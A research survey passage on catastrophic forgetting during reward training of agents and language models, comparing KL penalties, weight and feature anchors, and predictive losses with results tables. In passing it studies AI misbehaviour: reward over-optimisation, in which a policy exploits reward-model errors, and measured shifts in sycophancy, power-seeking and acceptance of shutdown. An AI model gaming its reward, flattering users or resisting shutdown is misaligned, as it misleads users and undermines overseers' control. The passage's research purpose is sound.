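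Their toy example is simple enough to work through. An agent on a line has to walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back, and it moves right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $o$ is the observation. Suppose the agent already knows how to walk home. If a gradient step on the outward journey raises the score $wo + b$ there by 1, it changes the score on the way back by

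$$\frac{1 - c^2}{1 + c^2}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the value is 0.98, so learning to fetch the apple almost completely undoes what the agent learned about walking home. With $c = 1$, the value is zero and the two skills don't interfere. In the experiments, forgetting was indeed worse for small $c$. It was also worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part of the task it already knew.

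Wołczyk and colleagues compared four ways to retain skills. Kickstarting and behavioural cloning both penalize differences from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$, but in different states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big).$$

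Kickstarting uses the states that the agent currently visits, while behavioural cloning uses a stored set $\mathcal{B}$ of states from pretraining. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights by adding $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, where $F_i$ is larger for weights that affect the pretrained policy's actions more. Episodic memory keeps old experience in the replay buffer, so it works only with algorithms that have one.

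The hardest test was NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The pretrained policy had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of a rule-based bot's play, but it rarely left the first level.

| Training | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no reward training | 5,218 |
| Reward training from random weights | 776 |
| Reward training from the pretrained policy | 647 |
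| With EWC | 3,976 |
| With behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 |

Training on reward alone cut the pretrained agent's score by almost 90%, leaving it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the pretrained score. The runs with penalties also left out a bonus for random actions, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is very large.

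In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers pretrained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onwards, then trained it on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Behavioural cloning and EWC both kept the success rate stable. Agents with behavioural cloning also scored higher in the whole game than those without an anchor, whereas agents with EWC learned faster but levelled off at a lower score.

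The robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. It started with a policy that always succeeded at the last two tasks. Without a method to prevent forgetting, it forgot both before it had learned the first two, and did no better overall than a robot trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Behavioural cloning worked well even with only 100 stored samples, although performance on the last two tasks dropped more at first.

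A control experiment supports the explanation that skills decay when the agent doesn't use them. When the two familiar tasks came first in the sequence, an agent trained with ordinary reward training forgot nothing and did about as well as agents trained with the retention methods.

Some useful features remained after the pretrained behaviour was removed. Resetting the last layer of the pretrained networks made the starting policy random, but agents with behavioural cloning or EWC still learned faster than agents trained from scratch. However, in robots trained without an anchor, CKA showed lasting change in the policy's later layers. The early layers also drifted, but they became more like the original again when the robot returned to the familiar tasks.

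Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in the other two environments. The pretrained NetHack policy was already fairly good wherever the agent went, so copying it was useful. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot sequence, the agent began in states where the pretrained policy had not learned what to do. Kickstarting made the agent copy the policy there anyway, and did not protect the policy's good behaviour in later states. Even in NetHack, kickstarting was worse than behavioural cloning at preserving the ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle found deeper in the dungeon.

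Like kickstarting, the KL penalty in RLHF compares the current model with the original only on data the current model generates, though it uses the opposite direction of KL. During mathematics training, the penalty therefore resists the changes in mathematical behavior that developers want, without directly protecting the refusals they want to preserve.

### Five tasks in a row

Without an anchor, language models forget less than these agents, as the comparisons with SFT showed, but they still forget. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they used old datasets, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks in sequence: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

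| Training | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

CPO (continual policy optimization), the researchers' own method, adds an anchor to GSPO, a variant of GRPO, so the fair comparison for CPO is with GSPO. The anchor reduced the drop from 14.1 points to 2.4, and the model learned almost as well with it as without it.

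The RL models forgot about half as much as the SFT model. However, the SFT model learned to answer directly, while the RL models reasoned first, so the training signal is not the only difference between the two rows.

To explain the forgetting, Luo, Wang and colleagues derive a bound on how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model just after that task and $\pi$ the model later on. If rewards on the task range over a width $B$, the difference in average reward is at most $B$ times the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so with at most $H$ tokens and an average of $\bar D$ per token,

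$$\big|\,\text{reward}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \text{reward}(\pi)\,\big| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$ on the earlier task's prompts, using answers sampled from the old model. The usual penalty is the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$, on the new task's prompts. A model could keep that penalty at zero and still change every answer to the old prompts. The new prompts can stand in for the old ones only if the two sets are similar enough.

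The bound's numerical value is nearly useless. With rewards of 0 or 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 per token gives a limit of 1.01, which rules out nothing. The bound still helps identify which divergence to control.

The researchers' claim that the ordinary KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting is too strong. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ raised final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from navigation, which had a final score of 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the penalty also reduced forgetting, but only because the model learned less, and it lowered final accuracy from 44.3% to 42.3%. The researchers report no run with this penalty for the 8-billion-parameter model.

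They also wrongly describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting GRPO's KL penalty for reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without an explicit KL penalty and used KL divergence only to predict forgetting.

CPO tries to limit divergence on earlier tasks without storing their data. For small weight changes $\delta_k$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,\delta_k^2,$$

if one ignores interactions between weights. $F_k$ measures how sensitive the old model's token probabilities are to weight $k$, as in EWC. Calculating $F_k$ requires old data and extra computation, so CPO instead assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most for it. After each task it adds the top 2.5% of weights in each weight matrix to a protected set (10% for the smallest model), then penalizes the absolute size of any later change to them.

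The theory behind this shortcut is shaky, though the experimental results are much stronger. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which weights with larger gradients move further, but the experiments used a version of Adam, which largely evens out the step sizes. The approximation also calls for a squared penalty, yet a squared penalty on the same weights reached only 57.4%, barely above GSPO's 55.9%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the selection matters, and the absolute penalty seems to work by keeping most of the selected weights almost unchanged.

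CPO is not designed to protect pretrained concepts. It protects no weights during the first task, and later protects those that reward training changed most, which may not be the ones that a concept of harm depends on. Even so, the model's average score on 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3 after CPO, compared with 50.9 after GSPO. At least one of the 11 scores fell sharply after CPO, from 68.2 to 49.4 on RealWorldQA, a test about photographs of everyday scenes.

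Forgetting may be much milder when the tasks have more in common. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built five sequences of reasoning tasks, with each sequence drawn from a single category such as algebra or spatial puzzles. Later training with RLVR lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.5 points on average. In the one sequence where they compared the gradients of different tasks, 82% of gradient pairs pointed in broadly the same direction, so progress on one task usually helped the others.

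In this setting, a KL penalty towards the model from before each task did improve retention, as one would expect if the new prompts resemble the old ones. Better retention added 5.4 points to final accuracy, but slower learning of new tasks subtracted 5.0. EWC added 2.7 points through retention and had little effect on new learning. The best method mixed old prompts into training and had the current model answer them afresh, with no penalty for moving away from an earlier model. It raised final accuracy by 6.4 points, mostly through better learning. On one task sequence, replay with fresh answers reached 63.3%, compared with 49.9% for no replay and 47.5% for replaying stored answers from an earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for fresh answers in SFT.

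### Anchoring weights and features

An output penalty can miss internal damage, so some researchers anchor the inside of the network instead. The simplest weight anchor, L2-SP, adds $\lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. It needs no inputs, but it treats every weight as equally important. A feature anchor compares activations:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

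Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested both on CLIP, a vision model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They fine-tuned it to recognise, for example, types of land in satellite photographs, then checked whether it could still recognise other things, such as car models, textures and traffic signs. They measured concept forgetting as the drop in a linear probe's accuracy on these other images, refitting the probe after fine-tuning.

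All six existing fine-tuning methods in the study caused concept forgetting, and L2-SP caused the least. The study's own method, LDIFS, penalizes changes in the model's features. It caused even less forgetting than L2-SP without reducing performance on the new task. Penalizing changes only in the last layer's features was not effective, so LDIFS combines features from several depths.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied a feature anchor to the kind of reward model used in RLHF. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter one, and penalized changes in its last-layer activations on the answer's tokens. They tested it on the same dataset and on two others with different prompts and annotators. Each number is the percentage of answer pairs in which the model preferred the right answer.

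| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (training set) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that supplied the labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| No anchor | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Weight anchor (L2-SP) | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Feature anchor | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Both anchors helped most on the unfamiliar datasets, and the feature anchor was better on two of the three tests. Linear probes also predicted human preferences more accurately from the anchored model's activations than from the unanchored model's, by 4.1, 4.9 and 0.9 points on the three datasets. So the anchor kept, or helped to build, features useful for the task.

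Le and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The strongest anchor (0.01) kept the activations closest to the original, but the weakest (0.0001) gave the best accuracy. The weakest anchor allowed more drift than the strongest, but less than training without an anchor. The best value was at the edge of the range they tried, so an even weaker anchor might have worked better. Minimizing drift is evidently a poor goal in itself, since the model has to drift somewhat to learn the task.

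A feature anchor also can't make up for every mismatch between datasets. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the anchor reached 56.8% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its small teacher model. Changing the anchor's strength or layer didn't fix this.

Neither of these studies trained a model on reward, so they are indirect evidence about RL. The protection a feature anchor gives also depends on the inputs it is applied to, though less obviously than with the KL penalty. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, keeping $Wx$ the same for every training input fixes $W$ only along the directions those inputs span. So an anchor on mathematics problems could let the features of a harmful request change if that request's input to the layer has components outside those directions.

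### Keeping the bad with the good

A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves whatever that model does, including behavior developers would rather remove. Suppose the original model flatters users in 20% of its answers about their essays. If flattering and honest answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty still flatters 20% of the time. If honest answers earn 0.1 more and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of flattery fall by a factor of $e$, which leaves it in about 8% of answers. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 would almost eliminate flattery, but would also weaken the protection for the model's other behavior on those prompts.

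If the penalty is strong enough, the original model's preference can outweigh the reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) works out when this happens. For example, if the original model is 100 times as likely to give the worse of two answers, the reward for the better answer is 1 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the optimal policy still gives the worse answer about 14 times as often. The paper points out that this is the correct solution to the objective as written, so the remedy is a smaller $\beta$ or a better reward. It also mentions a related problem, called a "poisonous anchor", in which the original model keeps the trained model from finding new solutions.

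Choosing a better reference model can help. *ARMOR* trained a mathematics model to its best checkpoint, then used that checkpoint as the reference for further training, because anchoring to the original base model had quickly made performance worse. But a later checkpoint also contains any undesirable behavior the model has learned since training began.

Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention methods can stop an agent from improving on a poor pretrained policy. In NetHack, they reduced the kickstarting penalty during training so the agent could gradually depart from the policy it had copied. However, this weakens the penalty's protection of good and bad behaviours alike, and they leave open how to tell which ones an agent should keep.

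For value-related concepts, the most promising approach may be to anchor the model's features and leave its behaviour free to change. A model needs a concept of flattery to avoid flattering people, so developers would want to keep the concept while changing what the model does with it. Le and colleagues tried something similar by anchoring only the middle layers, which left the last ones freer to adapt. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, this gave slightly better accuracy on UltraFeedback than anchoring the last layer, but worse accuracy on the other two datasets.

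## Keeping a predictive loss running during reward training

A feature anchor keeps a model's activations close to their old values, while a predictive loss lets them change as long as the model can still use them to predict text. A predictive loss also needs no frozen copy of the original model. Predictive losses helped many game and robot agents that started with random weights. A pretrained model already has concepts that reward training could damage, and its developers often still have the text it learned them from.

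### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When they used PPO with a KL penalty, scores on several standard benchmarks fell. They then added next-token prediction on samples of GPT-3's original training text. The combined method, PPO-ptx, maximises

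$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the pretraining text. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

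| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The predictive loss repaired most of the damage, and it made little difference to how much people liked the model's answers.

Some of that damage was probably skills being suppressed rather than lost. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO scored 13.1 and PPO-ptx scored 15.2. A model trained only with SFT scored 15.8, so reward training can't explain most of the drop. Adding examples raised PPO-ptx's score by 18 points but GPT-3's by only 8, which suggests that PPO-ptx had kept a skill it didn't use by default. DROP also scores answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has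 learned to reply in full sentences loses points even if its reading comprehension is unchanged.

Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well. On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored the SQuADv2 and DROP scores. Raising $\beta$, even to 100 times its usual value, never fully restored them and lowered the reward considerably. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also reports that reward fell as $\beta$ increased from 0.05 to 0.3.

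The likely reason is that the penalty applied only to customers' prompts, while the predictive loss applied to text of every kind. In other respects the two are more alike than they look. The predictive loss on pretraining text is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\log\pi_\theta(x) = H(\mathcal{D}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $H(\mathcal{D})$, the entropy of the text, doesn't depend on the weights. If the pretrained model $\pi_0$ fits the text well, the last term is close to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The loss then works much like an anchor to the pretrained model on general text. Behavioural cloning, which protected the skills of game agents in states they had stopped visiting, uses the same direction of KL and also relies on stored data.

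This also explains why predicting other people's text prevented forgetting here, while SFT on other people's answers made language models forget. A pretrained model is already close to the minimum of its pretraining loss, so the average gradient of that loss is small until reward training moves the model away. In SFT, unfamiliar answers produce a large gradient from the first step.

SFT has already moved a chat model away from ordinary web text, so the predictive loss also works against changes that developers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, 31% of GPT-3's answers were true, compared with 55% for PPO and 30% for PPO-ptx, so the predictive loss cancelled the whole improvement. At 175 billion parameters the drop was much smaller, from 76% for PPO to 71% for PPO-ptx.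 Web text contains many misconceptions, and a model that predicts it well must be able to reproduce them.

The protection also weakened as training continued. When the researchers doubled the training length for the smallest PPO-ptx model, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Some later projects kept the method. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explored it as a way to preserve language skills and knowledge. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes adding a pretraining loss to PPO to reduce forgetting. The developers of the InternLM2 family of language models gave this loss a coefficient of 0.5 and used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, a far smaller proportion than OpenAI used.

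### A text loss in reward models

Reward models allow a cleaner comparison of training with and without a predictive loss. Developers usually build one by replacing a pretrained language model's token-prediction layer with a new head that produces a score. The new head starts with random weights, which can distort the features below it during training.

Let the score be $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features for an answer. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(w\cdot\phi^+ - w\cdot\phi^-)$, and gradient descent pushes the features of the preferred answer in the direction

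$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\phi^+} = (1-p)\,w,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct preference. The rejected answer's features get the opposite push. Suppose one feature tracks accuracy, another tracks harm, and the random head happens to start with weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Training then pushes the preferred answer five times as hard along the harm feature as along the accuracy feature, even if the labels have nothing to do with harm. The network can fit its training data this way by writing "preferred" over a feature that used to mean something else. On an unfamiliar prompt, that feature may still carry its old meaning, and the head will misread it.

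Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer beside the new head and continue to train it on text. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, so the method needs no extra data. For a long answer, $\log\pi_\theta$ is a large negative number and the second term is close to $\alpha\beta$ times the ordinary SFT loss. With their default values of 0.01 and 0.1, that weight is only 0.001.

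They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different amounts of preference data, then tested it on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows the percentage of pairs it ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Frozen features | Reward loss only | Reward and text losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
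| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the features was worse than keeping them fixed, as expected if the new head distorts them. This difference did not appear on MT-Bench, a second unfamiliar dataset. The text loss improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MT-Bench and by 1 to 3 points on the training dataset's test questions, so it helped most on unfamiliar inputs.

More preference data can sometimes bring the same benefit as the text loss. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 74.7% to 83.6%. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy was 86.7% without the text loss and 85.8% with it.

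Yang and colleagues also tried training the original output layer to prefer the better answer over the worse one, instead of imitating the better one. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well on HHH-Alignment (79.2%), but with 40,000 it reached only 71.6%. When data are plentiful, keeping the pretrained output layer in use may therefore matter more than text prediction. Le and colleagues later improved reward models on unfamiliar data with a feature anchor, which involves no text prediction.

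Better features also made the reward harder to exploit. In over-optimisation, a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so its score rises while the quality of its answers falls. Yang and colleagues tested for this by running PPO without a KL penalty and using a separate "gold" reward model to approximate human judgement. Gold scores began to fall early in training with ordinary reward models, but kept rising along with the reward when the reward model was trained with the text loss. They also tested weaker optimisation by choosing the best of up to 405 answers according to each 7-billion-parameter reward model. The gold score rose by 1.5 with the text loss and by 0.5 without it. But the gold model came from the same collection of preferences, so it would miss any error that both models had learned from those data.

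In these PPO runs, the text loss protected the reward model, while the policy had no predictive loss of its own. GRPO adds no new head to the policy, so distortion from a randomly initialised head can't explain any concept loss there. That distortion is more relevant to PPO when the policy shares its layers with a newly initialised critic.

### Agents that predict what happens next

Language models increasingly act as agents that run commands, use tools and read the results. A model can also be trained to predict these results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains this prediction with a reward, which is unusual.

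The agent first attempts tasks and records what follows each action. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the agent might go to a side table and receive a list of the objects on it. In training, the model reads the history and the action, reasons about them and predicts the result. A separate embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, measures how close the prediction is in meaning to the real result. The reward is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model to increase this reward. The comparison method, SFT, trains the model to reproduce the exact words of the same results.

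The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer service requests. They tested both models on six benchmarks of general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, science and programming. After training on ALFWorld, the average score fell by 4.9 points with SFT and 1.9 with RL. After training on τ²-Bench, it fell by 1.3 points with SFT and 0.5 with RL.

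Both methods had the same events to predict, so a predictive target doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. The training signal and the source of the words seem to matter more. SFT pushed the model towards the environment's wording, while RL reinforced the model's own descriptions if they were accurate. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it learns from its own fresh answers (on-policy data). However, the RL version also reasoned before predicting and had a KL term in its objective, and the SFT version had neither, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to on-policy data.

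The effects on the tasks themselves were larger. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Prediction by SFT | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction by RL | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction by SFT, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Prediction by RL, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Training the agents to predict with RL helped them act, even though this stage gave no reward for completing tasks. A control with the same data and amount of training, but rewarded only for correct formatting, reached just 15.1% and 32.2%, so the benefit came from prediction and not just from practice with the format. SFT on the same results nearly destroyed the agent's ability to play ALFWorld. Training with task reward then brought the agent to about the same level as one that had skipped SFT, so whatever SFT had disrupted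 was evidently easy to recover or relearn.

In these experiments, the researchers trained models on prediction first and then on task reward, and measured forgetting between the two stages. The results therefore can't show whether keeping the predictive loss during reward training would protect a model from forgetting.

### Blocking gradients in robot models

Robot models combine the two kinds of training at the same time, although the second is imitation instead of reward. Developers start with a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the web, and attach a new module that controls the robot's movements. This module starts with random weights, like the head of a reward model, and its gradients normally flow back into the pretrained part, or backbone.

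Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these gradients harm what the backbone has learned. Their method, knowledge insulation, blocks the gradients and trains the backbone on prediction instead. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(x_{j+1} \mid x_{\le j}) + \big\lVert(\omega - a) - f_\psi\big(\text{sg}(h_\theta),\,a^\tau\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

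The first term covers ordinary text about pictures as well as robot movements written as tokens. The second term trains the action module $f_\psi$ to turn random noise $\omega$ into the correct movement $a$, given a mixture $a^\tau$ of the two. The module takes the backbone's activations $h_\theta$ as input through a stop-gradient, so only the first term changes the backbone's weights $\theta$.

The clearest benefit was in following instructions. When a person told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, the insulated model did so, while π0, an earlier model that lets the gradients through, picked up a piece of rubbish instead. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model averaged 0.55 and π0 averaged 0.49, but each score has a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance.

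Freezing the backbone would fully protect its knowledge, but robots with a frozen backbone scored 0% because the pretrained features didn't contain enough information about movement. Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in reward models, where frozen features fell behind once there was enough preference data. In both cases the features had to change for the new task, and a predictive loss let them change.

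Blocking gradients from reaching the backbone and training on the original kind of data were partial substitutes. Without the block, robots still followed instructions well if training included captions, questions about pictures and similar data. Removing those data hurt instruction following most when there was no block. The data were also particularly important for picking the right object when it had never appeared in the robot training. A block can keep new gradients from overwriting a concept such as "colander", but it doesn't give the model practice using that concept.

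Driess and colleagues measured what the robots did, usually over ten attempts per task, and did not probe the backbone for particular concepts, so a robot that ignores the word "spoon" may still represent the concept. The method also depends on having a useful predictive target for the new task. In RLVR, the model learns to solve the problems from the reward gradient, so blocking that gradient from the whole model would stop this learning.

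### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether adding a predictive loss to RLVR helps preserve concepts. There is good reason to try it, because *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that openly available reasoning models had become worse at basic skills such as perception. ReMind, the replay method of Qin and colleagues, improved both GRPO and its variant DAPO, but it protects performance on solved problems by rewarding new answers to them, so it doesn't test a predictive loss.

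Researchers could train two identical models on the same mathematics problems with the same RLVR reward. One would also have a next-token loss on general text, weighted by $\gamma$ as in PPO-ptx, while the other would have $\gamma$ set to zero.

The predictive loss might preserve concepts merely by slowing the model's change during training. To rule this out, researchers should compare checkpoints that have reached similar reward and moved equally far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the mathematics problems. They shouldn't also match the divergence on harmful requests, because reducing that divergence might be one of the predictive loss's benefits.

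Two more versions would help to explain any benefit. One would replace prediction with a KL penalty towards the original model on the same general text. If it worked equally well, the benefit would come from the choice of inputs rather than the predictive target. The other would remove everything related to harm from the text. If the concept of harm then deteriorated while other concepts survived, the loss would protect only the distinctions needed to predict its text. This would be useful to know before choosing the text, since training on web text also preserves misconceptions.

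Researchers would need to test the result with refitted probes and interventions for harm, honesty and other concepts, as well as benchmark scores. They would also need a training run that does some damage, such as the sequence of five visual tasks that Luo, Wang and colleagues used. If the model trained on reward alone keeps every concept, the comparison can't show whether the predictive loss would have protected them.

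## Value-related concepts under reward training

Elcock and colleagues made many of the measurements such an experiment would need, but they compared RLVR with SFT and did not add a predictive loss. They trained two Qwen and two Llama chat models on either mathematics or programming. Before and after training, they tested each model on 15 aspects of behaviour unrelated to either task, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping, power-seeking and acceptance of shutdown.

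### Rewards that ignore values

Each of the 60 results below is for one model and one aspect, averaged over the two training tasks. A result counts as equivalent if a statistical test ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points in either direction.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change (points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

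Of the 60 results under SFT, 28 improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same. The largest changes were in safety and in controllability, which includes power-seeking and acceptance of shutdown. All three shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

Averaging over the two tasks could hide some changes. If sycophancy rose by 8 points after mathematics and fell by 8 after programming, the table would show no change.

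For each of seven concepts, the researchers also measured how far apart two sets of examples were in the model's internal representations. SFT moved the sets closer together for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, but had little effect on stereotypes or on coordination with other AI systems. RLVR largely kept the original separations. Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. These correlations pool checkpoints from different training runs, and SFT changed both representations and behaviour more than RLVR did. This difference could produce a correlation even if representations and behaviour did not affect each other.

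Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models. The next table lists 112 results without averaging over tasks, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Penalty strength ($\beta$) | Average size of change (points) | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

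The strongest penalty halved the average change and moved some concept separations back towards their original values. It reduced improvements as well as harms. Every run used the same training schedule, so part of the reduction could come from the model learning less of the new task.

The penalty probably isn't the main reason RLVR changed so little. RLVR's penalty was only 0.005, and in this sweep a penalty ten times as large barely helped SFT. The comparison is rough, because the two methods weigh $\beta$ against different losses and RLVR had a lower learning rate.

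The main limitation is that the rewards were unrelated to values. The experiment therefore shows that value-related concepts can survive 150 to 200 updates under such rewards, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters and with one run per combination. Rewards that favour or punish value-related behaviour could have very different effects.

### Rewarding less toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a training signal that did concern values. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model:

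$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred text $y^+$ relative to the rejected text $y^-$, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. As in RLHF, the model is trained on preferences, but here the texts stay fixed during training.

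The researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 had written one continuation in each pair normally and the other while a classifier pushed it towards toxic language. The training reduced the model's average toxicity score on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text from 0.453 to 0.208.

To see how, they looked at the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of a transformer. Each neuron $i$ in these layers has two lists of weights, $k_i$ and $v_i$, and the layer's output is

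$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \text{act}(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and act is an activation function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. The researchers fitted a linear probe for toxicity and picked out the neurons whose $v_i$ pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

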